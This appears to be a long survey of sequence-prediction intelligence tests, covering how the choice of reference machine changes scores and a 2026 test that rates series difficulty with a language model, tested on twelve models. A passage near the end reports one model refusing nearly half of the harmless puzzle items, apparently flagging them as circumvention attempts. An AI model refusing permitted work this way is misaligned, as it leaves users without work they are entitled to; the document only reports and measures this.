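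No program can compute the score, or even decide in every case which of two predictors scores higher. Suppose one predictor always guesses 1, and another guesses 1 until some other program stops, then switches to a much better strategy. If that program never stops, the two predictors score the same; if it does, the second scores higher. A general method for comparing scores would therefore solve the halting problem. In practice, an examiner can only let the predictor play a finite number of rounds against chosen evaders.

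## How the choice of reference machine favours some agents

The no-free-lunch result shows that a test can rank examinees only if it gives some sequences more weight than others. Most of the theory gives more weight to simple sequences or uses simplicity to rate difficulty. Both approaches depend on the reference machine, the universal computer for which the tester measures program lengths. Changing the machine can change which sequences count as simple and which examinee ranks first.

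### The invariance theorem

The invariance theorem limits how much two machines can disagree. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a number c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every sequence x.

The proof relies on an interpreter, a program that makes one machine imitate another. If V has a 100-bit program for x, then U can print x by running an interpreter for V on the same 100 bits. K_U(x) therefore exceeds K_V(x) by at most the length of that interpreter. Similarly, K_V(x) exceeds K_U(x) by at most the length of an interpreter for U that runs on V. The constant c is the length of the longer interpreter.

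For any two fixed machines, c hardly matters on long sequences, because the gap per symbol shrinks to zero as the sequence grows. But Sterkenburg points out that this depends on choosing the machines first. If we fix the sequence and then choose the machines, the gap can be as large as we like.

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example in which s is the result of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary machine, the shortest program for s almost certainly has about a million bits. A second machine prints s when given the program 0, and when given any program that starts with 1, it runs the remaining bits on the ordinary machine. The second machine is also universal, but the complexity of s on it is one bit.

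The theorem doesn't guarantee that short test items keep their order of difficulty when the reference machine changes. The three published C-test items have difficulties of 9, 12 and 14. Even for a language of eight instructions, an interpreter has to define each instruction, which takes 80 bits at ten bits apiece. The theorem therefore allows a series with a complexity of 9 bits on one machine to have a complexity of up to 89 bits on another.

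The choice of reference machine affects a sequence's weight even more than its complexity. If changing the machine changes the complexity K by 80 bits, the weight 2^(−K) under the universal distribution changes by a factor of about 10²⁴. Hernández-Orallo notes that the invariance theorem gives some stability to large values of K, but small values determine most of the total weight. With a suitable machine, these weights can produce virtually any measure of performance.

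### Two small languages that reverse a ranking

Even an ordinary reference machine can change how agents rank. The plain language is the earlier toy language for letter series, with its eight three-bit instructions. The stepping language is the same, except that printing a variable also moves it forward one letter. Many real programming languages have a similar instruction, which reads an item from a list and moves on to the next.

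| Series | Shortest program in the plain language | Shortest program in the stepping language |
|---|---|---|
| a, a, a, a, ... | print X, jump (6 bits) | print X, X back, jump (9 bits) |
| a, b, c, d, ... | print X, X forward, jump (9 bits) | print X, jump (6 bits) |

Suppose two agents take a test made of these two series. The copier always repeats the last letter, so it learns only the first series. The reciter always names the next letter of the alphabet, so it learns only the second. If each series is weighted by 2 to the power of minus its program length, the copier scores eight times as much as the reciter in the plain language and an eighth as much in the stepping language.

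If we report the highest difficulty each agent passes, the winner still depends on the language. The reciter wins in the plain language because it passes the 9-bit series, and the copier wins in the stepping language.

The choice of language also changes the early guesses. After a single a, the shortest plain program predicts another a, while the shortest stepping program predicts b. An examiner who uses a shortest-program predictor to decide which early mistakes are unavoidable would excuse different mistakes depending on the language.

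Neither language is universal, so the invariance theorem doesn't apply to them. But we can build each into a universal machine whose programs start with 0 if the rest is a program in the toy language, or 1 if the rest is a program for some ordinary computer. Every length in the table then grows by one bit and the reversal remains, unless the ordinary computer has shorter programs for the two series.

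### A machine that turns the score into a test of one task

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank on universal intelligence, their weighted sum of an agent's results in all computable environments. They added that the ranking of the simple agents they considered was not particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine.

Hibbard proved in 2009 that the measure needs some constraint on the reference machine. For any computable environment μ and any small positive number ε, there is a machine on which every agent's total score lies between half its score in μ and half that score plus ε.

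To build the machine, choose n so that 2⁻ⁿ is less than ε, and treat programs as follows:

1. The program 1 runs the environment μ.
2. A program that starts with between one and n zeros, followed by a 1, never stops.
3. A program that starts with n + 1 zeros runs the rest of its bits on an ordinary machine.

On this machine μ has a complexity of one bit, so its weight is one half. The other environments each need at least n + 1 extra bits, so their weights total less than 2⁻ⁿ. With n = 10, an agent that is perfect in μ and useless everywhere else scores at least 0.5, while an agent with the opposite abilities scores less than 0.001.

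The proof assumes only that μ is computable and that the total reward in each environment lies between 0 and 1. Hibbard's machine is unnatural, so it doesn't contradict Legg and Hutter's observation about natural ones. But a tester who wants to rule it out needs a definition of "natural". The two toy languages also show that even ordinary-looking choices can reverse the ranking of simple agents.

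### Almost any score for almost any agent

Later results concern AIXI, a theoretical agent introduced by Hutter in 2000 that extends Solomonoff induction from predicting to acting. It weights all computable environments by their simplicity and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) notes that AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence if it uses the same reference machine as the measure.

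Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied what happens if the machines differ. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that there are finitely many possible actions and observations, and that the discount weights on future rewards have a finite sum. They prove that, for any small ε:

- For any measure, some choice of machine for AIXI brings its score within ε of the lowest possible score.
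- For any version of AIXI, some choice of machine for the measure gives AIXI a score of at most ε, while other agents score at least 1 − ε.
- For any computable agent, some choice of machine for the measure brings its score within ε of the highest possible score. This includes an agent that does nothing.

The second result has a short proof. Suppose AIXI's first action is to press the left button. An environment can then be defined that gives a reward of 0 forever after that action and 1 forever after any other first action. If this environment has almost all the weight, AIXI's score is close to 0. Hibbard's construction can't give an environment more than half the weight, because the shortest program has one bit. Leike and Hutter allow a wider range of weights, including 0.999 for a single environment.

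The first result uses a "dogmatic prior". For any bad but computable way of acting, there is an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent acts in this way, but never gives any reward again once the agent does anything else. If AIXI starts with a high enough weight on this environment, it will keep acting badly unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. Because AIXI never deviates, it gets no evidence against this environment, and the weight stays high.

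This can happen even when the task is to predict a sequence. Leike and Hutter give the example of a policy that gets every third bit right. A version of AIXI that is dogmatic about this policy is right a third of the time, while tossing a coin would be right half the time.

The failure comes from a lack of exploration, so one remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random using its current weights and acts for a while as if it were the real one. This can improve the agent, but it doesn't solve the examiner's problem, because the last two results on the list come from the weights in the measure.

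### What carries over to plain sequences

A plain sequence test contains no threats, and the examiner reveals the next symbol whatever the examinee guesses, so the examinee gets evidence against a wrong rule without having to explore. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction if it maximizes only the next reward.

No choice of reference machine can make Solomonoff induction fail forever on a computable sequence. The sequence's complexity limits the mistakes the method makes, and changing the machine raises this limit by at most a constant.

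The limit on mistakes can still be larger than the number of symbols in the test. If a rule takes 10 bits on one machine and an interpreter for that machine takes 80 bits on another, an agent using the second machine is guaranteed to make at most about 90 mistakes, which is useless in a test of 50 symbols. Ebtekar and colleagues, who defend Solomonoff induction, accept that its weights can be arbitrary on sequences of any fixed length.

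The results about scores carry over almost completely to sequence prediction, because Hibbard's favoured environment can be the task of predicting one sequence. For every computable predictor, we can build a sequence on which it is always right by adding the symbol it guesses at each step, and one on which it is always wrong by adding the opposite symbol. For the predictor that always guesses 0, these are 0000... and 1111.... A tester can put this predictor near the top by giving nearly all the weight to 0000..., or near the bottom by giving nearly all the weight to 1111....

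AIXI and Solomonoff induction are uncomputable, but a similar trick works against them if the score depends mostly on early rewards. Hibbard describes an environment that contains a table of AIXI's possible behaviour in the first n steps and gives AIXI no reward during those steps. The table is finite, so the environment is computable.

### The search for a natural machine

In 2010, Müller tried to define natural machines by how hard they are to imitate. In the example with a million coin tosses, the altered machine can imitate the ordinary one with a single extra bit, but the ordinary machine needs a program containing all million tosses to imitate the altered one.

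Müller used this difference to define a random walk among universal machines. The walk starts at any universal machine, which reads a random bit. The machine then treats the rest of its input as some machine would treat a whole program, and the walk moves to that machine. Further bits move the walk again. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, that share could serve as the machine's weight. Machines that are hard to imitate would get small weights, and a tester could average complexities over all machines using these weights.

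The walk has no such long-run shares. Müller constructs an endless chain of universal machines, M₁, M₂, M₃, ..., in which the walk goes from Mᵢ to the next machine with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁱ. The chance of following the whole chain is at least 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × ..., or about 29 per cent, so a walk that reaches M₁ may never return.

The method does work on some smaller sets of machines. In Müller's example, a certain bit string resets every machine in the set to the same chosen machine. If that string is three bits long, the chosen machine gets at least an eighth of the total weight, so the result depends heavily on which machine is chosen.

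Müller also gives a more general reason for the failure. If the method works for any set of machines, it works equally well when all their outputs are relabelled in the same computable way, so it provides no reason to prefer the original set. For example, if letters are relabelled so that keyboard order replaces alphabetical order, the series q, w, e, r becomes as simple as a, b, c, d was before.

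Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the reference machine must fail. A tester can still choose alphabetical order because the examinees learned it at school, but that reason is based on a fact about the examinees rather than about computation.

### Does more data remove the dependence?

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) restates Goodman's problem for reference machines. In Python, a program that prints 0 forever is shorter than one that prints ten 0s and then 1s forever. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the second program is shorter, so Solomonoff induction may predict a 1 after ten 0s.

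Defenders reply that the predictions on different machines converge as more data comes in. Each machine's version gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the weight that any other version gives it. A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that, with probability 1, the predictions of any two versions eventually agree. Rathmanner and Hutter add that the computable probability rules cover essentially any conceivable natural environment, so the assumption behind the method is very weak.

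This theorem is a good defence of Solomonoff induction as an ideal for endless sequences, but it doesn't help much with a test that stops after a few dozen symbols, because it doesn't limit how many symbols it takes for predictors with different reference machines to agree.

Solomonoff induction is also uncomputable, and defenders usually answer by pointing to computable approximations. Neth argues that they can't rely on both these approximations and the convergence theorem. Any computable predictor that gives probabilities has an opposite-symbol sequence to which it assigns probability zero. If another approximation gives that sequence a positive probability, the theorem doesn't apply, and the two approximations may disagree forever.

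Sterkenburg goes further and argues that saying a predictor "approximates Solomonoff induction" has no useful meaning until someone chooses a reference machine. For any computable predictor, we can design a universal machine that runs only that predictor up to some finite limit on computation. The predictor then counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction for that machine.

Sterkenburg also questions whether the theory supports Occam's razor. Solomonoff induction succeeds in the long run because it gives every computable rule some positive weight, whether or not simple rules get more weight than complicated ones. Shorter programs do get more weight, but any set of weights favours sequences that are simple in some language. A high score on a sequence test is therefore evidence that the examinee's preferences match the tester's, but showing that those preferences are good requires a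 separate argument.

### Choosing a small machine or averaging over several

One remedy is to use a machine with very few instructions, as the C-test does, which leaves little room to build in answers. But the size of a machine also depends on the language used to describe it. Leike and Hutter consider requiring short interpreters between the tester's machine and a standard one, but object that the standard machine must then be chosen instead.

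A reference machine can be strongly biased even if it needs only a short interpreter to simulate an ordinary one. The machine behind the dogmatic prior needs about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, or ten bits for ε = 0.001. The plain and stepping languages have the same number of instructions, but the copier and the reciter still rank differently under them.

A tester can also average the weights over several languages. In the average of the plain and stepping languages, the copier and the reciter tie. But if the tester adds a third language, in which printing a variable moves it back one letter, the copier leads by about 10 per cent. The choice of languages is still arbitrary, and Müller's result rules out one natural way of weighting all machines. Averaging is still useful in practice, because if an examinee leads in every language on a varied list, its lead is less likely to come from one odd instruction.

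### Changing the items

Another remedy is to drop the simplest environments, which carry most of the weight in universal intelligence. Hibbard proposes both a lower and an upper limit on the size of environments. This leaves finitely many environments, so their weights no longer have to shrink as complexity rises, and the tester can even give complex ones more weight.

The objection to a minimum program length is that the choice of machine also determines which items are simplest. A seven-bit minimum excludes a, a, a, a in the plain language and a, b, c, d in the stepping language. The reciter then wins in the plain language and the copier in the stepping language, so both rankings reverse but still disagree. Someone could also still design a machine on which a favoured sequence has a program just long enough to pass.

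Larger complexities make the ratings steadier in relative terms, since a gap of three bits is a smaller fraction of 200 bits than of 6. This doesn't help if the weights halve with every bit, because three bits then still change an item's weight by a factor of eight.

Using only unquestionable items, which have no rival continuation of similar complexity, protects the answers from the choice of reference machine better than it protects the difficulty ratings. Both toy languages continue the sequence a, d, g, j with m, but the shortest program for the sequence is 15 bits long in the plain language and 12 bits long in the stepping language.

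The choice of language can also affect whether an item has a clear enough answer to be used. After a, a, the shortest program in the plain language predicts another a and is six bits shorter than any program that predicts something else. In the stepping language, one nine-bit program predicts a and another predicts b. A tester who requires a margin of five bits would accept this item in the plain language and reject it in the stepping language.

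No test item can give its intended rule a large enough margin to guarantee that two reference machines agree on the simplest rule. Suppose the intended rule's program on machine U is δ bits shorter than that of any other rule that fits the sequence. On machine V, the intended rule's program can be longer by the length of one interpreter, and another rule's program can be shorter by the length of a second interpreter. The intended rule is still guaranteed to have the shortest program if δ exceeds the combined length of the two interpreters, which is 160 bits if each takes 80. But adding one exception to any rule produces another rule that fits, and specifying the exception's place and letter may take only ten bits or so, so δ can't be larger than that.

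### Natural sequences and stated biases

Hibbard suggests writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables. People describe the physical world largely in numbers, and numbers make it easier to recognise when a new situation resembles an old one. A reading of 20.1, for example, is close to one of 20.0, whereas two arbitrary symbols are either the same or different. Short programs with numerical operations would therefore tend to produce tasks that resemble the physical world.

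This is a good reason for the bias if the tester wants to know how an examinee will do in that world. But examinees can have very different surroundings. A rat encounters regularities of smell and place, while a trading program receives only prices. Their scores are hard to compare if each gets sequences from its own world, but giving both sequences from the tester's world favours whichever has more experience of it.

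The last option is to accept a bias and state it. Ebtekar and colleagues replace absolute simplicity with accessibility from an "information vantage point", meaning a universal computer and all the information an observer already has. Printing the text of *Hamlet* from nothing takes a long program, but someone who has memorised the play can reproduce it given only the title. They argue that the choice of computer then matters little, because this information includes any more suitable language the observer knows.

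This is a reasonable answer for a single learner. It also fits Sterkenburg's advice to think hard about which bias a method has or should have, since every usable method must have one. A tester can follow this advice by publishing the language used to rate the items. C-test ONE, for instance, rates items with a language model, so its measure of simplicity depends on what that model has learned.

A tester who states the reference machine's bias must still decide whose knowledge the machine should reflect when two examinees know different things. If both are scored with the same machine, the examinee whose knowledge is closer to the machine's bias has an advantage. If each is scored with a machine that reflects its own knowledge, the scores measure how well each examinee uses what it knows, and a higher score no longer means that an examinee would learn the same sequences faster.

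## Rating difficulty with a language model

C-test ONE, which Hernández-Orallo published in October 2026, uses a language model as its reference machine. The original C-test used a small abstract computer with no knowledge of the world. A program for that computer has to spell out the list of English monarchs to produce the series William I, William II, Henry I, so the series looks very complicated. A language model can produce the same list from a few words.

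A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A single step can carry out only some computations, but a model that keeps writing and reading its own text can carry out any computation if it has unlimited room for that text. If the model always picks the most probable next token, the same input always gives the same output. It can then serve as a universal machine whose programs are instructions in English.

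### The cost of a rule in bits

Counting tokens would be a poor way to measure the length of a rule. A typical model chooses among about 100,000 tokens, so each would count as about 17 bits, and a familiar phrase would cost as much as a string of unrelated words. Hernández-Orallo uses the model's own probabilities instead. A rule p made up of the tokens p₁, p₂, p₃, ... costs

c(p) = Σ −log₂ P(pᵢ | p₁, ..., pᵢ₋₁)

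bits. This is the formula for log loss, applied to the wording of the rule instead of to an examinee's predictions. At 17 bits a word, "days of the week" would cost 68 bits. In one item the reference model puts it at 26, because the later words of a familiar phrase are easy to predict.

C-test ONE uses the number of tokens the model writes, including any reasoning before the answer, as the running time in Levin complexity. Even a million-token reply would add only 20 bits.

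### Difficulty given the visible terms

The examinee sees the start of a series, so the difficulty should include only what those terms leave unexplained. If t is the visible part and s the continuation, the difficulty is

Kt(s | t) = min { c(p | t) + log₂ τ(p, t) }

where the minimum is over all descriptions p that lead the model to continue t with s. The cost c(p | t) is the cost of p for a model that has already read t, and τ(p, t) is the number of tokens the model writes. After 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, a model will usually write 11, 13 without any description, so c is zero and only the time counts.

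Hernández-Orallo gives the example of the series Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro. The rule "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" continues it with Albania and Greece. As in the original C-test, the item is unquestionable only if this rule is clearly simpler than its rivals, such as a list of the five countries followed by any others. A rival that only adds an exception to the rule, such as "except Albania", doesn't disqualify the item.

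The hint an examinee needs can be much shorter than the full rule, because anyone who has seen the five countries can tell that the series follows a coast and starts in Italy.

For the comparison with rival rules, however, the model has to rate each rule's complexity without the visible terms in its input. Otherwise, an instruction to repeat the input would get a complexity rating near zero, however long the series, and every item would have a simple rival rule.

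### From a theme to a rated item

Two models do most of the work. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash writes the items, and Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rates them. An item passes through five stages:

1. **Generation.** Gemini receives a theme, such as chess openings, and a target number of facts to recall and operations to apply. It writes a rule and the series that the rule produces.
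2. **Validation.** Gemini runs the rule again without seeing the first result. At least two of three runs have to agree, and a second set of three has to give the same series.
3. **Search for rivals.** Gemini rewords the rule to find a cheap version and writes up to six rivals for each of several opening lengths, from 5 to 60 terms. A program adds some standard rivals, such as repeating the opening. Qwen3-14B costs them all. The examiner uses the first of these lengths at which every rival costs over 20.6 bits more than the cheapest version of the rule.
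4. **Certification.** Qwen3-14B reads the opening and tries to write up to 20 further terms, with no help, with a hint or with the full rule. The cheapest description that works determines the difficulty.
5. **Examination.** The examinee reads the opening and writes the next five terms. It gets three attempts, and an attempt counts only if all five terms are right.

Gemini starts from the rule, so the answer is known even if no model could find it from the series. Certification then confirms that a fairly weak model can reach the answer by following some description.

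One item interleaves Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week, beginning 1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday. The version of the full rule that needs the fewest bits takes 131.5. After five terms, an instruction to repeat the opening takes only 138.9 bits, so the item is still questionable. After 13 terms, the best rival that the search found takes 165 bits, which is a wide enough gap to accept the item. By then the series has shown four tastes (sweet, sour, salty and bitter), and the next term should be umami.

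These are the descriptions that Qwen3-14B tried after reading the 13 terms:

| Description | Cost in bits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | failed |
| basic tastes | 30.8 | failed |
| 5 basic tastes | 31.6 | correct after 1,184 tokens |
| The 5 basic tastes | 39.5 | correct after 3,136 tokens |

The third description needs the fewest bits of those that work. The 1,184 tokens add 10.2 bits, which brings the item's difficulty to 41.8 bits. The examinees got 14 of 36 attempts right, and their most common mistake was to return to "sweet" after "bitter".

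That mistake is defensible, because adding the word "four" before "basic tastes" in the full rule gives a version that fits all 13 terms and continues with "sweet". This version would probably take only a few bits more than the intended rule, well within the margin of 20.6. Gemini did write a rival with four tastes, but in a wording that took more bits, so the item passed. Hernández-Orallo checked whether six rivals at each length were enough by seeing what would change with fewer, and found that almost nothing would. This suggests that more rivals of the same kind wouldn't help, but it doesn't show that the search finds the wording of each rival that takes the fewest bits.

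A check after the examination found three more certified items with a simpler reading. One shows "1 mary, 2 had, 3 a, 4 little, 5 lamb", and its intended answer starts the line again with "6 mary", although the nursery rhyme goes on differently. Another uses the last digits of the Fibonacci numbers but shows only those for Fibonacci numbers below 10, which are identical to the numbers themselves.

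### Results for twelve language models

Gemini produced 151 items, of which 107 were valid. With Qwen3-14B as the reference model, 71 of these were unquestionable and 51 were also certified. Hernández-Orallo gave them to twelve language models, from small ones such as OLMo-2-7B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Success fell as the calculated difficulty rose:

| Difficulty in bits | Items | Success of all twelve | Success of the six strongest |
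|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

The rank correlation between an item's difficulty and the examinees' average success is −0.79, where −1 would mean that success always fell as difficulty rose. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.87 to −0.67. Without the three flawed items the correlation is −0.84, though Hernández-Orallo identified them only after the results were in.

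This strongly supports the ratings, which use no data about the examinees' success, but it gives less support to the theory behind them, because simpler measures do nearly as well. The number of characters in Gemini's original rule correlates at −0.68 with success. Leaving out running time changes the correlation only from −0.79 to −0.78, so the results give little reason to prefer Levin complexity to description length alone. Hernández-Orallo keeps running time for theoretical reasons and expects it to matter more in tasks that need much longer reasoning.

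The full measure has a clearer advantage on difficult items. Among those above 101 bits, its correlation with the success of the six strongest models is −0.48, compared with −0.31 for the length of the original rule.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ten of the twelve examinees have such a score. A model's ability on C-test ONE is the difficulty at which its fitted success rate is one half. The correlation between this ability and the index is 0.87, with a wide confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.97 because there are only ten models. The correlation suggests that the test measures something other benchmarks also measure, but it can't show what that is.

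### The hardest items

Hernández-Orallo wants the test to measure future models, so it needs items that current models fail. The fitted success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, drops below one third at 190 bits, and the hardest item has 380 bits. The paper calls this range a "supra-intelligence window".

The range contains only ten items. GPT-5.6 Sol got 27 per cent of its attempts right and solved two of the items more often than not. The confidence interval for the share of such items it can solve is 3 to 56 per cent, so its real success rate could be above one third. Only one item is above 303 bits, so the top fifth of the scale depends on a single series.

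Some ratings in this range are too high. The search for a description that takes few bits can stop before it finds the best one, and for Qwen3-14B the description sometimes has to spell out a list that larger models have memorized. Two of the ten items had ratings of 242 and 237 bits, yet the six strongest models solved them in 61 and 78 per cent of attempts.

Others really were hard. In one series, rated at 303 bits, each term is the name of a snooker ball followed by a number. The rule for the number multiplies the position in the series by the ball's points value, squares the result, adds up the digits, adds the position, reverses the digits and halves the result if it is even. The examinees saw 60 terms. Most continued the colours correctly, but none got all five terms right in 36 attempts. Seeing the 60 terms saves only 12 of the 303 bits needed to state the full rule, because so little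 of the rule can be inferred from the numbers. In the item about tastes, seeing 13 terms saves 100 of 131.5 bits.

The ratings could instead be too low for a rule that is easy to state but almost impossible to guess, such as "the first byte of a standard hash" (a hash is a scrambling function used in cryptography). The test avoids such items only because the reference model can't compute the hash and so can't certify them. A stronger reference model with access to a computer could certify them, and it would give them a low difficulty.

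### Other reference models

Hernández-Orallo repeated the ratings with Qwen3-8B, a smaller model of the same family, and with Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which is about the same size as Qwen3-14B:

| Reference model | Unquestionable items | Certified items | Correlation with success | Highest difficulty in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 71 | 51 | −0.79 | 380 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76 | 32 | −0.53 | 190 |
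| Phi-4-reasoning | 80 | 38 | −0.72 | 187 |

The rating of an individual series can vary greatly between models. One series reverses the name of each month, keeps the first three letters and adds the month's number: yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5. Its difficulty is 50 bits for Qwen3-14B, 114 for Qwen3-8B and 128 for Phi-4-reasoning. Qwen3-14B could continue the series from the hint "Month names reversed", while the other two needed the full rule.

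The theory does little to limit such differences. Legg and Hutter note that the invariance theorem carries over to Levin complexity only if the machines can simulate each other in linear time. A small language model may be unable to follow a rule within its token limit, let alone simulate a larger model.

The ranking of the examinees is much more stable. Rankings from the three reference models correlate at 0.92 to 0.99, though partly because they are based on many of the same items and the same answers. The range of very hard items depends more on the reference model. With Qwen3-8B, no item is hard enough to bring GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted success rate below one third, and with Phi-4-reasoning the range shrinks to 178–187 bits.

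A reference model also has an advantage on its own test, because it can certify an item only if it can follow some description of it. Hernández-Orallo therefore left the three reference models out of the main results and tested two of them separately on the 28 items that both had certified. Qwen3-14B's successes correlated more strongly with its own ratings (−0.51) than with Phi-4-reasoning's (−0.33). Phi-4-reasoning's successes also correlated more strongly with its own ratings, but by a smaller margin. For the other twelve models, the two sets of ratings predicted success about equally well.

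*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) mentions a more robust rating based on more than the single easiest solution. C-test ONE has no such rating, but Hernández-Orallo tried giving each item the lowest of its ratings from the three models. This increased the number of rated items to 62 and left the correlation with success at −0.79. The ratings of the ten hardest items didn't change, because only Qwen3-14B had certified them.

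### Are the bits a ratio scale?

On a ratio scale, such as length or temperature in kelvin, zero means none of the quantity, and changing the unit multiplies every value by the same number. Hernández-Orallo argues that difficulty in bits may have this property. If so, changing the reference model should multiply every ability by the same constant.

The results fit a ratio scale well. Abilities measured with Qwen3-8B are about 1.46 times those measured with Qwen3-14B, and those measured with Phi-4-reasoning are about the same as those measured with Qwen3-14B. The lines relating the three sets of abilities have intercepts within 7 bits of zero, which is within the margin of error. But two of the twelve examinees have abilities near zero with every reference model, which makes an intercept near zero more likely. Without those two, the data are still compatible with a ratio scale, but the margins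 of error are wider.

Each extra bit of ability doubles the work of a blind search, so an ability of 160 bits corresponds to a search 2⁸⁰ times as long as an ability of 80 bits does. Even on a ratio scale, then, an agent that scores 160 isn't "twice as intelligent" as one that scores 80. Language models don't search blindly, and Hernández-Orallo leaves it to future work to compare ability with the computing power models use.

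### English and Western culture

Hernández-Orallo sees using human language as an answer to the old complaint that the choice of reference machine is arbitrary. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) instead aims for a "human-agnostic" measure. A language model's biases are easier to interpret than those of a small abstract computer, but they reflect a particular culture.

The items are in English, and their subjects include the British peerage, the order in which US states joined the Union, and *Hamlet*. Well-known texts qualify only if they first appeared in English before 1900. An examinee who doesn't know these things may fail an item even if it finds rules very well. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges this bias and suggests using other models to make versions for other languages and cultures. Until someone does, it is unclear how much the bias affects the rankings.

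The way a model divides text into tokens adds another bias. Few series made of punctuation marks got through the pipeline, and Hernández-Orallo suspects that this is partly because of the tokens. *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026), a study of the complexity of words such as "all" and "some", makes the general point that even if the choice of description language matters little, the choice of how to encode the objects strongly affects the predictions.

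### Refusals and Gemini's double role

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer in 100 of 213 attempts on the unquestionable items. Hernández-Orallo guesses that its safety filters wrongly flagged cryptic series as attempts to get around them. The main results therefore use a version that passes refused requests to another model, which supplied about two-fifths of the answers, so the score listed for Fable is for a mixture of models. Under the same arrangement, another model supplied about a tenth of the answers for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for Claude Sonnet 5.

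The remaining refusals count as failures, as do replies that reach the token limit without an answer. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, ran out of tokens in 73 of 213 attempts. Refusals were more common on difficult items, which could have exaggerated the link between difficulty and failure. But when Hernández-Orallo excluded the three Anthropic models' missing answers instead of marking them wrong, the correlation stayed at −0.79.

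Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote the items, checked them, marked the answers and took the test. Its marking seems to have been fair. Over 153 of its own attempts, it accepted one answer that a mechanical comparison rejected, and it accepted between zero and three such answers from each of the other examinees.

It is harder to rule out that Gemini 3.6 Flash has an advantage from having written the items. Its ability is 12 bits higher than expected from its Epoch score. This gap is not unusual, since GPT-5.6 Sol is 11 bits higher than expected and had no part in making the test. Hernández-Orallo also points to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had no part either and is 9 bits higher, but it may share tendencies with Gemini 3.6 Flash because they belong to the same family. A second set of items written by another company's model would be a better check.

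### No human results and no measure of learning speed

No people took part in the study, so nobody can yet say where an average adult would fall on the new scale. The trial of the original C-test did compare calculated difficulty with human performance. "Supra-intelligence" therefore refers only to items that are too hard for the tested models. People might find some of these items easier than the models do, or fail items that the models always solve.

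Like its predecessor, C-test ONE scores whether an examinee completes a series correctly, not how quickly it learns. The examinee sees the whole opening at once and gets no feedback. One item lists chemical elements by a rule that doubles their atomic numbers. The rule was probably unquestionable after 27 terms, but the examinees saw 60 because the search tried only a few opening lengths. A model that could have found the rule after 27 terms gets the same score as one that needed all 60.

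The extra terms also made a shortcut possible. By that point in the series, every block of eight elements appears twice, so an examinee can copy the next five terms from the previous block without knowing the rule. During certification, Qwen3-14B had to write twelve terms, and it couldn't copy the last four because they start a new block.

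## How people learn sequences

No human has taken C-test ONE, but for more than half a century psychologists have studied how people learn sequences. Few of their experiments require people to guess every symbol. Instead, people may write down the next few letters of a series, respond to each symbol as fast as they can, or listen for a wrong note in a familiar sequence.

### Letter series

In 1963 Herbert Simon and Kenneth Kotovsky described a computer program that continues letter series like Thurstone's. They wanted to explain how people solve such series and why some are harder than others, according to Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, in *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*. A 1973 version of the program works in four steps, which Holzman, Glaser and Pellegrino (1976), in *Process training derived from a computer simulation theory*, set out. On the series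 m, a, b, m, b, c, m, c, d, m, the steps look like this:

1. Find relations between letters. Two letters can be the same, neighbours in the alphabet, or neighbours in reverse order. Here m keeps returning, and the other letters move forward.
2. Find the period. The letter m returns at every third place, so the period is three.
3. Combine the two into a description, such as "m, then a letter, then the letter after it, starting one letter later each time".
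4. Use the description to fill the four blanks at the end of the series: d, e, m, e.

Kotovsky and Simon wrote each description in a compact notation and found that people generally had more trouble with series that had longer descriptions. The notation also records what a solver must keep in memory. In the example, the solver must remember only one place in the alphabet, because the third letter of each group always comes right after the second. In r, s, c, d, s, t, d, e, t, u, e, f, each group contains two separate pairs of neighbouring letters, so the solver must remember two places.

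Across 15 series, the rank correlation between description length and the number of errors was 0.80 for high-school students. Holzman and colleagues gave the same series to two groups of primary-school children and found correlations of 0.79 and 0.77. The children's results are stronger evidence because Kotovsky and Simon had based their model on adolescents and adults.

The children got 32 per cent of the blanks wrong when the answer repeated an earlier letter, and 72 per cent when it was the next letter of the alphabet. Of the two toy languages that rank the copier and the reciter differently, the plain language fits these children better. Repeating a letter takes a shorter program than moving to the next letter in the plain language, but a longer one in the stepping language. The percentages describe weaker solvers, though, because the experimenters kept only children who had failed at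 least 8 of the 15 series.

Practice also changes the scores. Children who had about two hours of training in the first two steps made 32 per cent fewer errors on a second test, while untrained children made 13 per cent fewer. In a second experiment, fifth-graders improved by about as much as the trained children just from taking four tests, but third-graders didn't improve. Comparing two people's scores can therefore mislead if only one of them has seen such series before.

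### Errors at the joints of a rule

Frank Restle and Eric Brown's experiment, published in 1970, was much closer to a step-by-step test. People repeatedly chose one of six buttons, and after each choice, lights above the buttons showed whether it was correct. According to *Serial pattern learning in pigeons* (Garlick, Fountain and Blaisdell, 2017), people typically erred by continuing a run such as 1, 2, 3, 4 or an alternation such as 1, 2, 1, 2 past its end.

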